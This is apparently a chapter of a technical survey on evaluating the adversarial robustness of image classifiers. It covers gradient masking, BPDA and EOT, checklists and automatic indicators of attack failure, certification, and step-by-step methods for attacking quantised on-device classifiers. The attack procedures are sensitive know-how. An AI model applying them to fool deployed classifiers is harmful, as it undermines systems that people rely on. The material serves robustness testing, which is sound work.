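High accuracy under attack may mean that the classifier is robust or only that the attack is weak. The history of failed defences gives reason to suspect the attack first. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences have lived up to their claims.

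### How gradients mislead an attack

Gradient masking is a common cause of failed attacks. The gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples, so a vulnerable classifier appears robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms that result from a defence's design.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because an operation has no useful slope or because the arithmetic loses precision. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, so the slope is zero, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to 1. The designers' own attack left accuracy at 50% for ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the exact encoding to compute the classifier's output but replaced it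 with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The straight-through estimator, which quantised classifiers also need, is a special case of BPDA.

Classifiers that use random numbers can produce random gradients. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the randomness adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. A single measurement gives 1.2 or −0.8, so the attack moves the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average of 100 measurements has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Under its designers' strongest attack, the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They had attacked a small, fixed set of resizings and considered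 a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new resizings at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence repeats a calculation many times. Over 50 repetitions, a gradient that is halved each time shrinks to about a millionth of a billionth of its original size, and one that is multiplied by 1.5 each time grows about 640 million times. PixelDefend, the defence that Uesato and colleagues broke without gradients, cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues ignored the cleaning when computing gradients, and accuracy on an ordinarily trained network fell from the reported 46% to 9%. Another option is to search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through it.

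A correct gradient can also be useless to an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plots the loss of a k-winners-take-all network and shows flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient describes only the current stretch, so the attack averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image for each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

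### The checks, in order

Before a full attack, a tester can check the gradient $g$ itself. For a small step $\eta$ in a random direction $v$, it should predict how the loss changes:

$$g \cdot v \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

*DRIFT* (2025) evaluated an image defence using ten random directions per image and step sizes of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Most mismatches were between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median gradient length was 1.67, so the gradients had neither vanished nor exploded. This test catches faulty code, but a k-winners-take-all network could pass it if the step size $\eta$ is small enough to stay on one flat stretch.

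**An unlimited budget should drive accuracy to zero.** With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. Any accuracy above 10% at this budget therefore means the attack has failed.

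Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence based on error-correcting codes that had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Its implementation chained exponentials and logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable, but its designers had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations, changed the loss, targeted each wrong class in turn and added restarts. At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

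Testing an attack with unlimited changes also works for audio. One defence tried to detect adversarial speech by comparing the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even with unlimited changes, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the attack. Their own version always succeeded, and the largest change it made to a recording had a median of 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector.

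The tester should also plot accuracy against ε, increasing ε until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy rises anywhere along the curve, the attack is faulty, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does.

**More steps should not weaken the attack.** An attack that saves its best input can't lose ground by continuing. If extra steps help a great deal, the original attack stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another, at ε = 0.01:

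| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Added a different attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeated that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who checked only the number of steps would have stopped at 10%.

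**Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks** because they can correct their direction after each step. If FGSM, a one-step attack, breaks more inputs than PGD, an iterative one, PGD has probably become stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single input. The loss should move mostly in the intended direction, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

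**A white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much as black-box and transfer attacks do.** Extra access can't weaken the best possible attack, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack can be improved. On an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, the white-box attack used by the defence's designers left accuracy at 80%, but examples transferred from another network lowered it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues recognised this as a sign of gradient masking, and their BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

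The tester has to compare the attacks input by input. Suppose PGD breaks 600 of 1,000 inputs and Square breaks 550, including 90 that PGD missed. Together they break 690, so accuracy under attack is 31% rather than the 40% measured with PGD alone, and the tester should find out why PGD failed on those 90. A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence that a claimed accuracy is right. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

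**Random noise should not outperform a gradient attack.** Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. If this finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack needs to be improved. The cause may be gradient masking, but it can also be randomness in the classifier. Trying a few thousand random changes brought one classifier of handwritten digits below 50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then found that it mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time because its own random estimates varied so much, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

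Comparing attacks with one another can miss a weakness that they all share. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore modify the network slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, and check whether the attack finds it. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 to 2020

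Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness was claimed but not proven. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the reported figures.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist that includes the checks above and others like them, each of which would have exposed a flaw in some published evaluation. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

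In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they had chosen from leading conferences. Unlike most earlier defences, nearly all of these had already faced adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for the defence under test. But the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They chose the defences before knowing the outcome, though they chose for variety rather than at random. The result is strong evidence that the evaluations were poor, but Tramèr and colleagues don't conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless.

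One of the 13 defenses was a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits change suspiciously. It easily detects ordinary attacks, because PGD makes the classifier unusually confident and the Carlini–Wagner attack leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that noise changes its label. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged over the noise. The detector's reported detection rate had been 71.4% at ε = 8/255. Under their attack, the classifier mislabeled every image and the detector flagged none.

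Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks fundamentally flawed, and see no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Tramèr and colleagues add that adapting an attack to a defence can't be automated. They advise starting simple, attacking the whole defence if gradients can pass through it, and otherwise targeting the part that matters most. They also recommend a consistent loss, meaning one where a higher value always makes a stronger attack. They don't treat this as a strict rule, and against EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of one full-precision and two low-precision networks, they knowingly used an inconsistent loss and still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

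### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned part of this detective work into six automatic tests:

| Indicator | What it measures | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Whether the gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | BPDA, or a numerically stable calculation |
| Unstable predictions | Average relative change in the loss at 100 random points very close to the input; 10% sets it off | EOT, or averaging over nearby inputs |
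| Silent success | Whether the attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a harmless input | Save the best input |
| Incomplete optimisation | Share of the total improvement in the loss that came in the last ten steps; 1% sets it off | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | Whether the input fools the surrogate but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
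| Unconstrained attack failure | Whether the attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

For example, if the loss improved by 3 in total and by 0.06 in the last ten steps, the share is 2% and the attack needs more steps. The tester applies the first two indicators to about ten inputs before running the attack, because either problem would make a full run pointless. The next three use the attack's results, and the last is for attacks that still fail with no other explanation.

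Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each. The reported accuracies ranged from 32% to 95%, and repairing the evaluations lowered them to between 0% and 9%. Neither an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under attack nor an adversarially trained one with 48% triggered any indicator, so high accuracy alone does not trigger them. The 9% came from a k-winners-take-all network that still triggered two indicators, which correctly showed that the attack could be improved. Silent success affected the PGD code in four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

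They also tested six newer robust classifiers with Auto-PGD. The unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten inputs for each classifier, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try other losses, but don't show whether accuracy at ε = 8/255 would fall, or by how much.

### Screening before the full evaluation

The open-source program Auto-ART (Talluri, 2026) checks for gradient masking before running attacks. It flags a classifier that shows at least two of three signals: an average gradient length above 0.1, a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that is highly sensitive to noise. A separate score estimates robustness by comparing the distances between classes with the distances within them, in the network's last layer before the logits. On ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, computing this score took about a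 thirtieth of AutoAttack's computing time and gave a similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order.

In the main result, the screen detected masking in 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 100%). Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach at least 92% on those same 12 set-ups, so the figure doesn't show how well the screen would do on new ones. It also doesn't include the rate of false alarms.

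The gradient signal is questionable. It goes off when gradients are long, so it would miss a classifier whose gradients have vanished, since that classifier would score close to zero. *DRIFT* also presents a median length of 1.67 as healthy, which is far above the threshold. Among the ten classifiers, the signal went off for the two with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. Less robust networks may simply have larger gradients, so the result is weak evidence of masking.

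Auto-ART also attacks each classifier under several kinds of perturbation limit, including the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. Average accuracy across them was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under $L_\infty$ alone, and the worst result was 23.5 points lower. The gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points, although Talluri's abstract gives it as 23.5. The classifiers were generally weakest under $L_1$. General robustness therefore can't be inferred from one norm. These results don't disprove the classifiers' published accuracies, which apply only to $L_\infty$, and the size of the gap depends on the budget chosen for each norm.

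### What formal certification offers and costs

A classifier can pass every check in this section and still be vulnerable to an untried attack. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Certification, by contrast, proves that no change within ε can alter the label the classifier gives a particular input. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If a classifier has 35% certified accuracy and an attack reduces its accuracy to 48%, its accuracy under the strongest possible attack within ε is between those two figures.

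The hand calculation for the three-input linear classifier is a proof of this kind, since it showed that the label is safe for any ε below 0.057. For a deep network, a verifier can instead pass ranges of possible values through the layers. These ranges are often too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. The excess builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to certify a safe input. Auto-ART uses such a verifier only for networks with fewer than a million parameters.

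Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, no change with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, $R$ is 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 image, that guarantees safety against $L_\infty$ changes of only about 1.5 brightness levels, far short of the usual eight. The tester has to estimate $p$ from samples, so each certificate also carries a small chance of error. At a 0.1% chance of error, even 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.38, and 1,000 certify 0.62. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the device would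 have to run the network many times for every input.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where possible, but noted in 2019 that most proof methods needed networks designed for them, and that the best uncertified defences often appeared orders of magnitude more robust. Such a proof, or certificate, also covers only the input it was computed for and the stated norm. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes larger than the certified limit but hard to see, and obtains a certificate for the wrong label. Verifiers can also be wrong, and Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that revealed bugs in three established ones.

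## Attacking a quantised classifier

Most white-box attacks rely on the input gradient, which rounding makes zero almost everywhere. Suppose one operation in a classifier rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.1. An input of 0.42 becomes 0.4, and so does every other value between 0.35 and 0.45. The output is flat there, so the derivative at 0.42 is zero. An attacker can instead estimate the slope from two nearby points, but this fails if the points are too close together. Points 0.005 on either side of 0.42 both round to 0.4, so the estimate is also zero. At 0.449, the two points are 0.444 and 0.454, which round to 0.4 and 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The straight-through estimator computes the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. It gives a slope of 1 at both inputs, which is the average slope of the rounding function over many steps.

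An attacker can estimate a gradient from queries by comparing the outputs at two points, one on either side of the input. If the rounding step is 0.1 and the true gradient is 1, points 0.005 on either side fall on the same step for nine inputs out of ten, giving an estimate of 0. The tenth gives 10, so the estimates average 1 but none of them is right. Points 0.05 on either side span exactly one step and give 1 almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a spacing close to the rounding step.

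PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so for a single rounding operation, estimating the derivative as 10 works as well as estimating it as 1, but an estimate of 0 gives PGD no direction to step in. In a deep network, however, each entry is a sum over many paths, and a tenfold error on one path can outweigh the others and reverse the sign.

Rounding the inputs or activations makes a classifier's output a step function of the pixels. Rounding only the weights doesn't, because they stay fixed during an attack. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared CIFAR-10 networks with 1 to 4 bits, some with only their weights rounded and others with their activations rounded too. ZOO, which estimates gradients from class scores, reduced accuracy to 0% on every weight-only network but left it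 at 56% to 83% when activations were also rounded. On those activation-quantised networks, a Carlini–Wagner attack with the straight-through estimator left accuracy at 5% to 11%. Neither attack limited the size of the change, so these figures show whether the search worked, not how robust the networks are at a particular ε.

### Gradients through simulated rounding

An attacker who has the architecture, integer weights, scales and zero points can rebuild the classifier in a training framework. The rebuilt model converts each stored weight to the real number it represents. Wherever the device rounds an input or an activation $x$, the model applies a quantise–dequantise step, shown here for unsigned 8-bit numbers:

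$$\hat{x} = S\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/S) + Z,\ 0,\ 255\big) - Z\Big)$$

The forward pass uses this formula unchanged, so the predicted label includes the effect of rounding. The backward pass replaces the slope of the formula with 1 inside the range that the integers can represent and 0 outside it. PGD, Auto-PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack then run as they would on any other network.

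Hao and colleagues note that an attacker can recover a quantised classifier from a device without retraining. They ran PGD on three 8-bit ImageNet classifiers produced by quantisation-aware training, with ε = 8/255, 20 steps of one brightness level each and no random start. The attack fooled the classifiers on 98.4% to 98.7% of the images they had classified correctly.

PGD can fail to make any progress if the code saves the rounded input after every step. Suppose the classifier rounds its inputs to multiples of 0.04 and PGD moves by 2/255, or about 0.008, at each step. A value of 0.48 then moves to 0.488 and returns to 0.48 every time. The attack should keep an unrounded copy of the input and round only in the forward pass, much as quantisation-aware training keeps an unrounded copy of the weights. After three steps, the copy reaches 0.504, which the classifier rounds to 0.52.

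The straight-through gradient is also only an approximation. It gives a slope of 1 even for a change so small that rounding erases it, and these errors can build up over many layers. Bernhard and colleagues found that successful ZOO attacks changed images less on average than successful Carlini–Wagner attacks, and they attribute this to ZOO's better estimate of the slope. The evidence for that explanation is weak because the averages exclude failed attacks. On the 2-bit network, ZOO lowered accuracy only from 87% to 83%, so it probably succeeded mainly on images that were very easy to attack.

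Clipping can also weaken an attack, because an activation outside the representable range passes back no gradient. If many activations are outside the range, the attack loses much of its gradient information. A second run that uses a slope of 1 everywhere may find more adversarial examples.

Finally, the simulation may not match the device. When Zhou and colleagues converted phone models to a framework that supports gradients, the quantising operations typically changed the outputs by 0.1% to 1% of their range. Resizing operations changed the outputs by up to 5%, because the two frameworks interpolate differently. A tester who checks only the rounding could miss the larger error from resizing.

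### Attacking the full-precision twin

An attacker who has the full-precision version of an integer model can compute exact gradients on that version and use them to build adversarial examples for the integer model, without knowing its scales or zero points. The attack fails when the two models respond differently to the same change in the input, which can happen even if their clean accuracies are close. Hao and colleagues tested a full-precision ResNet-50 that was 72.1% accurate and an 8-bit version that was 70.1% accurate, but on 8.1% of the images exactly one of the two was right. PGD examples built on the 8-bit version nearly always made it misclassify, but the full-precision version still classified about 41% of them correctly.

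Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks with different bit-widths. They suggest this happens because rounding can map the original and altered values to the same number, which removes the change, and because the two networks' gradients can point in different directions. Their measurements on networks of 1 to 4 bits don't support the claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on devices, that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantised targets than against full-precision ones. However, they trained each network separately, so the weights differed by more than rounding. An 8-bit model made by rounding a trained network is much closer to the original, so attacks should transfer to it more easily.

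Using the whole budget, or setting the Carlini–Wagner margin κ above zero, is better here because a slight shift can undo the result of a minimum-norm attack. Bernhard and colleagues tried κ values from 5 to 25. This improved transfer but made the changes larger, except when the source or the target had both binary weights and binary activations.

### Querying the integer model or copying it

Query attacks run unchanged on the integer model, but rounded scores can cause errors in both random search and gradient estimation. If the device returns probabilities in steps of 1/256, then 0.991 and 0.993 both become 254/256, and a random search such as Square will discard useful changes that are too small to alter the rounded score.

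Methods that make larger changes are more likely to succeed. SPSA, a gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues introduced for testing defences, changes all the input values at once in random directions and compares the resulting scores. In Bernhard and colleagues' tests at an ε of about 0.03, it reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 networks with 2 to 4 bits for weights and activations. On the network with binary weights and activations, accuracy was 16% under SPSA and 66% under an iterated form of FGSM. This gap is a sign of gradient masking.

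Rounded scores don't affect decision-based attacks, but their binary searches should stop once both endpoints round to the same input, because further queries would return the same label.

An attacker can also train a surrogate on the target's outputs. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) did this for 8-bit classifiers with 50,000 queries that returned only labels. The surrogate works in floating point and has exact gradients, but they are the gradients of a different classifier. Hao and colleagues reduced one source of mismatch by quantising a surrogate too, which required 12,811 ImageNet images that the target's makers had not used.

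### When softmax saturates

Even when an attack on a quantised classifier has a good method for passing gradients through the rounding step, it can fail because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as happened with some full-precision defences. The backward pass starts at the logits with the error signal $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

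If two classes have logits of 40 and 0 and the first is the true class, the wrong class has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so the exact error signal is $(-4 \times 10^{-18},\ 4 \times 10^{-18})$. The true class's probability is too close to 1 for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the first entry becomes 0. The second entry stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near zero. The remaining gradient is tiny and misleading, because it includes the effect of raising the wrong class's logit but not that of lowering the true class's. When the gap between the logits reaches roughly 100, the second entry becomes zero too, and PGD stops moving.

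Multiplying both logits by 0.1 leaves the label unchanged, since 4 is still larger than 0. The wrong class's probability becomes $1/(1+e^4) \approx 0.018$, and the error signal becomes (−0.018, 0.018), so the attack can now use both logits.

The best scale depends on the gap. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how much rounding error can distort the gradient while an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded. Their upper limit on the relative error is proportional to

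$$\frac{1}{c\,(1-p_y)},$$

where $c$ is the scale and $p_y$ is the true class's probability after scaling. With two classes, this is smallest when the scaled gap is about 1.28. For a gap of 40, the best scale is therefore about 0.032, and it makes the limit nearly four times lower than a scale of 0.1 does. An earlier loss function that Yu and colleagues build on divides the logits by the gap between the highest two, so that the scaled gap is always 1.

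*David and Goliath* reports that 70% of the estimated gradient entries were zero for a 32-bit CIFAR-10 network and 88% for its 8-bit version. Integer rounding can't explain the zeros in the 32-bit network, but saturation or a finite-difference spacing too small for 32-bit arithmetic might.

### PGD++

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, turned logit scaling into an attack on binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1. Their PGD++ is ordinary PGD with the logits multiplied by a scale β before softmax. The input gradient is then

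$$\nabla_x L = \beta\, J^{\top}\big(p(\beta) - y\big).$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each input number. If β is very large, softmax saturates and the error signal $p(\beta) - y$ vanishes. If β is close to zero, the gradient vanishes because it is multiplied by β. Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways to choose a value in between.

**Network Jacobian scaling** sets β to 1 divided by the mean singular value of $J$, estimated from 100 test images. Singular values measure how much the network stretches small changes in different directions, so after scaling the average stretch is 1. The mean was 35.3 for a ResNet-18 with binary weights, which gives a β of about 0.028, and 8.1 for the full-precision version.

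This β may still leave the error signal too small, so the method also keeps the true class's probability below $1-\rho$, with ρ = 0.01. Let $d$ be the number of classes and γ the gap between the highest and lowest logits. For a correctly classified input, no wrong class is more than γ below the true one, so

$$p_y \le \frac{1}{1+(d-1)\,e^{-\beta\gamma}} .$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be less than $1-\rho$ and solving for β gives

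$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho} .$$

For two classes with a gap of 40, the limit is 0.115, so the example's scale of 0.1 is small enough. For ten classes with the same gap γ, the limit is 0.17.

**Hessian norm scaling** chooses β separately for each image. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes with the input. The attack tries 100 values, picks the one that gives the largest Hessian norm, and keeps it for all later steps. In a network made of linear pieces with two classes, the Hessian is proportional to $\beta^2 p_y(1-p_y)$, which approaches zero at both extremes of β and is largest when the scaled gap is about 2.4. In the example, β would be 0.06 and the error signal 0.083. For a one-step attack on a ResNet-18, this search raised the time per image from 0.015 to 0.093 seconds, while Jacobian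 scaling added almost no time.

Gupta and Ajanthan tested PGD++ on the CIFAR-10 test set with ε = 8/255, 20 steps of size 2/255 and one random start per image. The table gives the results for Jacobian scaling. Hessian scaling was never more than 0.01 points worse on these networks.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
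| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The binary networks' apparent robustness to PGD was an artefact of the attack. Running PGD from twenty starts didn't reveal this, and neither did tuning the step size, because a zero gradient stays zero whatever the step. Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the zeros directly, using the ℓ2 norm of the gradient's sign vector, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image if no entry is zero. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average norm was 44, and scaling brought it back to 55. If the zeros came from images whose entire gradient was zero, about a fifth of the images had such gradients, which is close to the share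 that PGD failed to fool.

A different loss would also have exposed the problem on this ResNet-18, since PGD with the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. But the DLR loss was not always enough. Auto-PGD with that loss left 8.23% accuracy on the VGG-16 with binary weights. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, PGD with the DLR loss left 4.57% and Square left 21.45%.

A fixed scale can weaken PGD. On an adversarially trained network with binary weights, accuracy was 41.29% under plain PGD, 54.24% under PGD with a fixed scale of 0.1, and about 39.3% under PGD++. The fixed scale probably did worse because a very small scale makes the class probabilities nearly equal, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once instead of concentrating on the nearest one.

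Low precision alone doesn't cause saturation. Gupta and Ajanthan report that binary ImageNet networks showed no masking, and that plain FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Those networks keep their first and last layers in floating point and multiply each layer's values by a scaling factor. The CIFAR-10 networks of Bernhard and colleagues also had a full-precision last layer, and iterated FGSM reduced accuracy to 7% on both the binary-weight network and the full-precision one. The precision of the last layer is therefore a plausible cause of saturation, although the two groups' networks differ in other ways.

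Gupta and Ajanthan expect PGD++ to help with multi-bit networks that have the same problem, but they tested only binary ones, so their results don't show that a typical 8-bit classifier saturates. A tester can check for saturation by measuring the classifier's logit gaps. Scaling by β can't replace the straight-through estimator, because a zero slope multiplied by β is still zero.

### Whether white-box attacks work on deployed integer models

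Researchers disagree about what to call an attack on a floating-point copy, partly because they disagree about what is technically possible. Costa and Pinto say that nobody can run a white-box attack on the integer models of TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for microcontrollers, because the number of fractional bits varies between layers and, within a layer, between the input, output and weights. They add that the straight-through estimator doesn't apply to these models. Huckelberry and colleagues also treat direct gradient attacks as unavailable, so they train surrogates. Zhou and colleagues and Hao and colleagues take the opposite view.

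An attacker can handle the varying formats because each scale is a fixed number in the model file, and the quantise–dequantise formula can use a different scale for every layer. The exact gradient of a network with rounded activations is zero almost everywhere, so it isn't useful to the attacker, but an attack needs only a direction that leads to wrong labels and a way to check the result on the real model.

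The objection is stronger against conversions that leave out the rounding. Zhou and colleagues' tool replaces the quantising operation with division, addition and clipping. This gives the same gradients as the straight-through estimator, but the attack then runs on a network that doesn't round, so it doesn't account for changes that rounding erases in the real one. The converted models' accuracies were still within 1.4 points of the originals' on nine classifiers.

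The size of the permitted change mattered more. Zhou and colleagues' 89.03% success rate comes from one ImageNet classifier at an $L_2$ distance of 0.01. At the same distance, success was below 3% on four of the other eight classifiers. At a distance of 1, PGD on the converted models fooled all nine originals on at least 96% of images, while PGD on separately trained surrogates fooled them on 2% to 41%. Zhou and colleagues say that models on devices usually have 8-bit precision, but they don't say how many of the nine were integer models.

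Comparing the outputs of the simulation and the device's model on the same inputs could settle most of the disagreement. If every integer matches, an attack on the simulation is a white-box attack on the same classifier. If some differ, it is a transfer attack from a very close surrogate. Bernhard and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing a model and knowing its implementation on the device. An attacker may have every weight and still not know how the chip rounds. Hao and colleagues ran their ImageNet tests on a server, so their success rates above 98% apply to simulated 8-bit classifiers and could differ on a device.

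### A procedure for quantised targets

The steps below assume that the tester has the deployed model file and can run it.

1. Record the bit-widths, scales, zero points and software version, and note which layers stay in floating point. Measure clean accuracy on the deployed software.
2. Build a simulation that rounds wherever the device does. Compare its outputs with the device's on several hundred inputs, and fix any mismatch or report it.
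3. Take the logits from before softmax. Measure the gap between the highest two, and count how many input-gradient entries are exactly zero.
4. Run PGD or Auto-PGD through the simulation with the straight-through estimator, using several starts. Use at least two losses, such as the cross-entropy with a scale chosen for each image and the DLR loss (or the margin loss if there are only two classes).
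5. Attack the full-precision twin at the full budget, if it is available, and keep the results as further candidates.
6. Run Square and a decision-based attack on the integer model itself. Any method that estimates slopes should use a spacing of at least one input step.
7. Convert every candidate to the format that the device receives, and check that it is still within ε.
8. Classify the converted candidates with the deployed software, preferably on the device. An input counts as broken if any valid candidate for it gets a wrong label.

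If the attacker supplies image files, step 7 rounds pixel values twice, once when the tester saves the image and again when the classifier reads it. Suppose a pixel is at brightness level 100, ε is 8/255 and the classifier's input scale $S$ is 0.02. The attacker may choose any of the 17 levels from 92 to 108, which the classifier rounds to just four values, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42. If the attacker instead writes integers directly into the model's input and ε applies to the values they represent, only 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42 are within the limit.

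Very small changes are the most likely to disappear. A change with an $L_2$ distance of 0.01, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, shifts each colour value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. Saving the image in 8 bits would erase the change.

The final check on a device doesn't have to take long, because the search has already happened in the simulation. Checking 1,000 candidates would take about half a minute to four minutes at the speeds Huckelberry and colleagues measured for a small CIFAR-10 classifier on three microcontroller boards.

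## What attacks on quantised image classifiers have found

Researchers disagree about whether low precision protects an image classifier. *David and Goliath*, by Costa and Pinto, cites Ji Lin and colleagues, who found quantised networks more vulnerable than full-precision ones, and Kirsty Duncan and colleagues, who found them more robust. Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit classifiers are generally more robust than 16-bit and 32-bit ones. Several results that favour low precision come from attacks that stop working on quantised networks, and another attack within the same budget might succeed more often.

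### Three classifiers for microcontrollers

Costa and Pinto tested a CIFAR-10 network, a person detector trained on Visual Wake Words, and a coffee-plant disease classifier. They rounded the weights and activations of each trained network to 16 and to 8 bits. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 network scored 88.3% at 32 bits, 88.2% at 16 and 87.5% at 8.

Each attack was tuned with the aim of pushing the full-precision network's accuracy below chance, then run with the same settings on the quantised versions. This favours the quantised networks, since the attacks were not tuned for them.

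With a budget of 0.015, or 3.8 brightness levels, a direct Square attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 6.1% at 32 bits, 16.4% at 16 bits and 82.3% at 8 bits. When Costa and Pinto gave the 8-bit network the images that Square had made for the 32-bit one, its accuracy was only 29.9%. The 82.3% figure therefore overstates how well 8-bit rounding defends the network, because the direct attack missed most of the adversarial examples that exist.

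Costa and Pinto call this gradient masking. Square doesn't use gradients, so a more likely cause is that the 8-bit network's scores are too coarse to show small improvements. Square normally changes every pixel, but on the 8-bit network it changed an average of only 1,126 of an image's 3,072 numbers, which suggests that it often found no change worth keeping. The changed numbers moved by 0.0156 on average, slightly over the budget, which rounding 3.8 levels up to 4 would explain.

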